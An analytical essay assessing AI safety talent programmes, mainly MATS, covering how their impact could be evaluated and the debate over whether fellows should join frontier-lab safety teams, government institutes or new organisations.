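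None of the programs in the table appears to have published a test like this. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 programs, found none that had published a comparison group of any kind, a follow-up of rejected applicants, or a randomised trial. Every program that mentioned a counterfactual relied on asking participants. The audit puts spending on such programs at $70 million or more. It partly excuses the lack of evaluation because most programs are small and run by people with no spare time and no training in evaluation.

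Using an outside evaluator doesn't solve the problem unless the evaluation includes a comparison group. AI Safety Camp, the oldest program in the audit, had already commissioned an assessment from Arb Research. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin disclosed that Arb's directors were alumni of the camp and that its organisers could comment on the report before publication. Their assessment is more independent than a program's own survey, but according to the audit, there was still no published comparison of the camp's attendees with similar people who didn't attend.

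The choice of outcome matters too. *Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores Were Not Predictive* compared application scores for an introductory effective altruism fellowship with how involved people later became in the university's group. In the discussion below it, the organisers recalled only about three rejected applicants who had become involved at all, each of whom had reapplied and completed the fellowship. That could be because the fellowship had a huge effect, or because students avoid a group that has rejected them or join only through its fellowship. Jobs are a fairer outcome, because a lab can hire someone whom MATS turned down.

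MATS has more of the necessary data than most programs, but comparing the careers of applicants just above and just below its most obvious cutoff would show nothing about what the program does. That cutoff is on a score that helped decide which Empirical applicants reached the mentors in summer 2026. According to the overview of the selection analyses, applicants who barely passed almost never made a mentor's list. Their chance of attending MATS was therefore close to zero, nearly the same as for applicants who barely missed the cutoff.

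The cutoff score is unclear. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* gives it as 0.00, but the 892 ordinary applicants whom the review turned down averaged 1.78, and the 14 lowest scorers who passed in the usual way averaged 0.06. Either something other than the score decided many of these cases or the analyst made a mistake. Reviewers also let in 133 people because they were recommended for particular streams.

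A better comparison would be between the last people each MATS stream accepted and the first people it put on the waiting list. Mentors had ranked everyone in both groups, so all of them had impressed at least one mentor. MATS could look up where both groups worked two years later.

Reapplications would complicate the comparison. About 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before, and *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 15.2% of them made a mentor's list, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Of the 188 people on those lists whose history MATS knew, 86 (46%) were returning applicants. Someone just below the cutoff in one round could become a fellow in the next, so over two years the test would partly measure the effect of starting MATS sooner.

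Many people who fail to get into MATS evidently keep working towards a career in the field, and some become stronger candidates without it. Others may just have learned to write a better application.

Small samples are a bigger obstacle. With 50 people on each side of the line and about half of them finding safety jobs, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 20 percentage points. Combining cohorts to get 250 people on each side would reduce it to about nine, still too wide to detect the eight-point difference in the example. A test on one or two cohorts could rule out a very large effect but couldn't distinguish a modest one from none.

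The result would apply only to borderline applicants. Someone like Arthur Conmy, who had already written strong papers, might gain much less from MATS than the last person admitted. The test could also exaggerate how much a program adds to safety teams. If a fellow just above the cutoff took a job that someone just below it would otherwise have got, the difference in hires between the two groups would grow by two while the team stayed the same size.

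Following up the applicants wouldn't take much work. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, one person examined more than 600 profiles by hand and found that around 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety. MATS already has the names of the 189 people who received offers or were put on the waiting list for summer 2026.

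## The dispute over supplying the labs

If the programs do cause some of the lab hires they report, the value of those hires depends on what the new researchers achieve inside the labs and what they could have done elsewhere. The fullest argument about this took place in 2024, in the comments under MATS's retrospective on its winter 2023–24 program.

The dispute began over the employers that fellows had most wanted to meet, which were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A commenter named Akash, who worked in AI policy and admitted that this might be a source of bias, suspected that most fellows could do more good at a government AI safety institute, at METR or in a new organisation. Ryan Kidd replied for MATS. Neel Nanda also replied, saying he was "obviously pretty biased" as a Google DeepMind employee.

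Kidd has interests on more than one side of the dispute. He became MATS's chief executive in 2026 and is also on the board of Catalyze Impact, which helps people start AI safety organisations.

### Why send people to the labs?

Kidd wanted safety teams to be larger, with members who had more research experience and a stronger commitment to reducing AI risk. He thought MATS helped with all of this. By training more good applicants, it probably led the labs to hire more safety researchers in total. If someone was going to take a capabilities job anyway, he even preferred that it be a MATS alum, who might care more about the risks than whoever else would have taken it. But he accepted that MATS would also have made that person a better researcher, which would count against the program if they used their skills to build more powerful models.

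Nanda defended only jobs on alignment and similar teams, and said it would be bad if fellows were joining capabilities teams. He thought it extremely important that whichever company first builds AGI (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work) have an excellent alignment team. Some alignment research requires direct access to the most capable models. Most fellows are early in their careers, so they can learn a lot from a lab's experienced staff, especially about engineering.

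The argument about learning would also support working at a lab for a few years and then moving to a government institute. If many people did this, the labs would be training staff for the employers Akash cared about. Nobody seems to have published how many do.

Kidd has since been more specific about which research needs frontier models. In early 2026, he told The Cognitive Revolution that interpretability researchers hardly need them, because the best openly available models are about as capable as the frontier models of a short time before. He thought that some research on control and oversight did need them, such as work on weak-to-strong generalisation.

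In that research, a weaker model supervises a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI system more capable than they are. The researchers train the strong model on the weak model's answers, including the mistakes, and test whether it does better than the weak model. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model would get 80% after training on correct answers. If the strong model gets 75% after training on the weak model's answers, it has gained three quarters of the possible improvement. The result may not hold for a larger gap in ability, so researchers want to repeat the experiment whenever a more capable model appears.

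Interpretability was the largest research area in the winter 2023–24 cohort. Kidd later said that most of the fellows working on it could have continued outside a lab, though with fewer colleagues in their field. Needing access is therefore a good reason for some fellows to join a lab, but it doesn't explain why the labs were so popular with the whole cohort.

### Employers with more trouble hiring

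Akash argued that MATS could do more good by training people for employers other than the labs, but didn't claim that training them for lab safety teams was harmful. Labs are popular and can pay far more than governments, so they could probably find good safety researchers without much help.

The number of researchers a program adds to an employer's staff depends on how many vacancies would otherwise go unfilled. Suppose a program trains ten people who could work at either a lab or a government institute, and each employer has ten vacancies. Without the program, the lab would fill eight and the institute would fill three. Sending all ten people to the lab would add two researchers, while sending them to the institute would add seven. If the institute had only four vacancies, it would gain one.

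In reply, Kidd asked how many people the institutes, METR and Apollo Research were hiring, and whether the jobs were mainly technical. He also wondered whether policy jobs would go to newcomers with a technical background or to people who already had policy experience. Neither he nor Akash had figures.

The later evidence is mixed. Kidd's account of lab managers with money and unfilled posts suggests that the labs couldn't easily find everyone they wanted. But some people who work on recruitment for the field say that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while vacancies for other jobs, such as communications, senior operations and chief-of-staff posts, may attract hundreds of applications but no more than five people who meet the main requirements. Both accounts rely on experience and anecdotes, and they may describe different levels of seniority. If the second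 account is right, another research fellowship does little for the employers with the worst shortages.

A commenter, probably Kidd, suggested in reply to Akash that people were choosing labs partly for pay and working conditions. Each person might reasonably take the better-paid of two useful jobs without considering how many others were doing the same. The commenter argued that MATS could add to this problem only if labs kept hiring and policy and governance organisations failed to make attractive offers, and thought both unlikely. By Kidd's account, however, Anthropic's alignment science team was still growing fast in early 2026.

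The other alternative was to start new organisations. One commenter thought that $300,000 would pay for about three people and their computing for nine months, and that founders could reasonably expect to raise it. Kidd thought the amount was a little low and knew alumni who had struggled to get funding. Nanda was sceptical because he thought that starting an organisation was very hard and that inexperienced researchers would do better to get a job first.

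Kidd has since argued for more founders. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he wrote that many research agendas could absorb more people, and that most talented people were still outside the field. This shows that he sees the labs as only one of the places that MATS should supply. It is consistent with his defence of lab jobs, because the people who would make good founders may not be the ones safety teams want to hire.

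### Did MATS create the preference for labs?

Kidd thought the labs were popular mainly because fellows wanted to continue their research and the labs had leading teams in the most common areas. Akash replied that MATS influenced which areas were common, because it chose the mentors and the mentors chose the fellows. A program with many interpretability mentors would naturally produce people who wanted interpretability jobs. ERA, another fellowship, had decided to give two thirds of its places to governance and technical governance, and Akash wanted MATS to consider a similar share.

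They disagreed less than it might seem. Kidd said that fellows generally liked the idea of working at a government institute or an evaluation organisation, but would rather continue their current research. He also acknowledged that the MATS selection process might have made this preference almost inevitable, because to get in, applicants had to show strong interest in a particular agenda.

The mix of research has changed since then, with less interpretability and more evaluation of models. If Akash was right, newer fellows should be more interested in working at the institutes and less interested in the labs. MATS could test this by repeating its question about employers, preferably with a higher response rate and a separate question about where fellows want to work.

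Kidd defended the small number of governance places by describing MATS's attempts to find mentors. In winter 2022–23, MATS supported two well-known researchers, Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo, but neither accepted fellows beyond the initial training phase. MATS later approached other governance researchers, some of them on Akash's recommendation, but most weren't interested. It had four governance mentors for summer 2024, twice the minimum it had promised in the retrospective.

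Kidd concluded that MATS wasn't giving up good opportunities in governance, because it had enough money for more mentors if they appeared. This was a fair answer in 2024, when many of the people MATS asked were unwilling to mentor. It doesn't fully explain why governance was still such a small part of the program in early 2026, because low ratings from MATS's own selection committee also kept down the number of governance mentors.

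Kidd also told The Cognitive Revolution that governments need technical research before they can regulate well. A demonstration of a model deceiving its users can persuade a policymaker to act, and a reliable test gives a regulator something specific to require. On this view, someone who develops such tests helps governments even while working at a lab or nonprofit.

MATS has looked for ways to serve both kinds of employer. In late 2025, it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and came up with six ways to prepare people better for jobs. Two of these were placing people directly in policy work and giving them access to production codebases, the large bodies of software that companies run on.

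### Can lab mentors judge motives?

When Akash asked about the program's culture, Kidd pointed to the high ratings that mentors had given fellows for "value alignment", or commitment to reducing AI risk. Another commenter found this unconvincing because many of the mentors worked at labs or closely with them. People who had made that choice themselves, the commenter argued, were poor judges of whether others were joining labs for prestige and then persuading themselves that it was for the good of the world.

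Kidd replied that 63% of the fellows rated 5 or lower had a lab mentor, compared with 27% of the rest. He also gave averages for the two groups of mentors:

| | Lab mentors | Other mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of their fellows | 7.3 out of 10 | 8.0 out of 10 |
| Fellows they rated 6 or higher | 78% | 90% |

Lab mentors evidently weren't giving everyone top marks. Kidd suggested that they might have been more discerning than other mentors or had more fellows with weak commitment, and thought both were probably true. The critic thought the second explanation was much more likely, and guessed that lab mentors would prove somewhat less discerning if MATS could compare mentors who had similar fellows.

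The numbers are too small to decide between them. The low-rated group was 15% of a cohort of 63, so it had at most nine people, and 63% of a group that small can only be five out of eight. If one of those five had worked with a mentor outside the labs, the share would have been 50%. A total of 53 rated fellows would fit the 15%, 63% and 27%, but not the percentages in the table, which may be averages across mentors with different numbers of fellows. With that total, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction about 6% of the time.

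MATS could learn more by having someone outside the labs rate the same fellows. Its research managers already meet most of them every week. If the managers also gave lower ratings to the fellows with lab mentors, that would suggest those fellows really were less committed. If the managers rated both groups about equally, the lab mentors were probably stricter.

The critic, whose main concern was independence, accepted that lab researchers care whether their work does good, but doubted that they could judge it fairly when their jobs depended on not finding it harmful. Even a perfect rating for commitment wouldn't resolve this concern, because a fellow could deserve it and still be wrong about the effects of joining a lab. Kidd objected to any suggestion that the lab researchers MATS worked with were unconcerned about their impact. But he had already told Akash that well-intentioned young researchers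 might change their values after joining a lab, or find it hard to raise the alarm there. MATS was planning a workshop on safety culture in labs for that summer.

Doubts about motives came up again in 2025. *Simon Lermen's Shortform* quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that by the end of MATS half the participants couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Based on his experience as a fellow in summer 2023 and summer 2025, Lermen thought this was "somewhat true". He had met fellows in 2025 who seemed never to have thought about the question, though he believed most were very concerned.

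Lermen wanted MATS to say openly that AI could kill everyone, partly to deter people who saw the program as a step towards a well-paid lab job. He also proposed a closed-book test in which applicants would explain, for example, why a system trained by reward might start to seek power. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes the risk ranking that MATS used for summer 2026, which didn't involve explanations of this kind.

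Some people who replied to Lermen put less weight on belief in existential risk. One argued that senior researchers already had more good ideas than they could carry out, so the field mostly needed people with technical skill. This commenter added that someone could build excellent tools for alignment research out of curiosity or pride in the work. Another replied that a person with those motives would probably find it more satisfying to help build more powerful AI, and that MATS has no control over people after they leave. The first commenter later partly changed their mind, saying that mentors might focus on finishing the current project, so MATS should give more weight to what fellows would do in the long run.

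### Alumni in capabilities work

In the 2024 alumni survey, one of 72 respondents reported doing capabilities work, the smallest published figure. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* lists three capabilities jobs among the cohorts it covers. One person was on Anthropic's pretraining team, and another combined pretraining with alignment there. The third worked on "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator, which many people wouldn't call capabilities work.

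Two of the three answered too late for MATS to include them in its statistics. Including them would triple the count, to three out of 74, or 4.1%. More than 80 alumni of those cohorts had not replied to the original survey. Kidd also mentioned an alumnus who joined a lab's capabilities team but moved to safety projects as soon as possible. A survey would have counted that person as a capabilities or safety researcher depending on when they answered.

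A much larger figure appears in the discussion under *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. A commenter who was almost certainly Kidd wrote that MATS's long-term career data showed eight alumni employed in safety for every one in capabilities. If the eight include all of the 75% of alumni whom MATS counts as working in the field, about 9% are in capabilities:

75% ÷ 8 ≈ 9%

The share would be lower if "employed" leaves out independent researchers and doctoral students. It could still be several times Kidd's earlier estimate of 2%, which covered only capabilities jobs at frontier labs. People at other AI companies may account for the difference.

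Whether 9% would be too many depends on how much harm one capabilities researcher does compared with the good one safety researcher does. Another commenter in the same discussion used made-up numbers to show why the share might not matter much. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS added 500 to each group, the ratio would fall from 10:1 to 7:1, even though half of the alumni had gone into capabilities.

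The 500 new people are a 50% increase for safety but only a 5% increase for capabilities. This makes the program look good to someone who mainly wants safety research to keep up with capabilities, but worse to someone who mainly wants AI development to slow down, since 500 more people are now speeding it up.

At the reported ratio of eight to one, the program does more harm than good only if:

harm from one capabilities researcher > 8 × benefit from one safety researcher

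Kidd thought it would take about 100 typical capabilities researchers to cancel out one new safety researcher, though he said a figure of ten wasn't crazy. Either figure would make the program clearly beneficial. But both figures are guesses, and the calculation assumes that safety researchers do good.

### Does safety work speed up AI?

Some critics reject that assumption, and Kidd accepts part of their argument. He told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work". He compared capabilities work to a plane's engine and safety work to its steering. Once passengers trust a plane to reach their destination, they board it and then want it to fly faster. His example is RLHF, which researchers developed to make models follow people's intentions. It also helped turn language models into popular products, which brought in more money for development.

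He was evenly divided on whether this had sped up AI unnecessarily. He said the idea was already around and someone else would soon have done it. He also argued that commercial pressure makes it very likely that someone will build AGI, so safety researchers should try to make safer systems good enough to compete. If a company can make its model safer without making it much worse, regulators can more easily demand the same from its rivals. Kidd still called the race between the labs reckless and thought that slowing it down was ultimately a job for governments.

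If Kidd is right that safety work also advances capabilities, counting job titles can't show whether MATS has sped up AI. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* raised the related concern that methods that make today's models reliable may help companies sell them and build the next ones, but fail on systems much more capable than people. Surveys would count someone doing that work as a safety researcher, even though the work might leave the world worse off. The commenter had once believed an extreme version of this argument but no longer did.

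Other critics worry that the movement lends the labs credibility. Remmelt, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, complained about the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism. The board listed jobs that helped labs grow commercially, including product engineering and IT support, as ways to tackle the world's most pressing problems, and it described Anthropic as a safety and research company. After the complaint, 80,000 Hours removed one of the jobs but left most of the others.

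The complaint was about a job board, not a training program, and a general engineering job is further from safety work than anything Nanda defended. But MATS could have a similar effect. A lab that employs many respected safety researchers may look more responsible than it is, and MATS uses the labs' names to attract applicants. The reputation a lab gains this way would be hard to measure.

The broadest criticism is that efforts to bring people into AI safety helped to create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and may therefore have done more harm than good. Habryka found this plausible but not obvious. He thought that anyone who blamed the AI safety movement for the labs should also credit it with decades of public concern about the risks. Asya, who wrote the essay and works for the grantmaker that funds MATS, thought that without the movement the world would have faced the same risks with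 less understanding and little extra time. She also expected such programs to have much less effect on the speed of AI development now that so many other people and investors are involved.

As a rough test of whether a program does good, Habryka asked whether it sends people to places whose incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, or to places where their main incentive is to help others understand what is going on. By this test, a job on a lab's safety team, which Nanda would count as a success, could count against MATS almost as much as a job in pretraining, because the employer is the same.

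### Do former fellows stay?

There is little evidence about how long alumni remain on lab safety teams. The published totals for MATS show how many alumni worked in the field at a single point in time, but don't follow individuals from year to year. A reader of one large dataset of fellowship careers asked what share of alumni worked at frontier labs, at which labs and in which roles, and called this the biggest unanswered question.

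Suppose 50 alumni have jobs on lab safety teams. Over the next two years, ten of them move to capabilities work and ten newer alumni take safety jobs. The total is still 50, but a fifth of the original group has left safety. To detect this, MATS would need to report where the same people worked one, three and five years after the program. Its long-term career data might already allow that. Its opt-in survey from 2025 can't replace that data.

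Individual alumni have moved in several directions. When MATS profiled Johannes Treutlein, he had worked on safety at Anthropic since 2024. The alumnus Kidd mentioned moved from capabilities to safety within a lab. Peter Barnett, another alumnus, was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute when it switched from agent foundations to technical governance, and he switched with it. He stayed in AI safety, but a survey limited to technical alignment research might have counted him as having left.

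### Facts and strategy

Better records could settle several of these disagreements. MATS could show how many alumni stay on safety teams and whether fellows' preferences follow the mix of mentors. The institutes and labs could publish how many safety vacancies they have and how long they take to fill. If the labs filled theirs within weeks while the institutes' stayed open for a year, Akash's argument would be much stronger, and Kidd would have good reason to send more people to government.

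Even with complete records of where every MATS fellow went to work, people could still disagree about whether the program had helped. Kidd and Nanda expect someone to build AGI and want capable safety researchers involved when it happens. A critic who thinks the labs could still be slowed down may believe these researchers are making the labs faster and more respectable.
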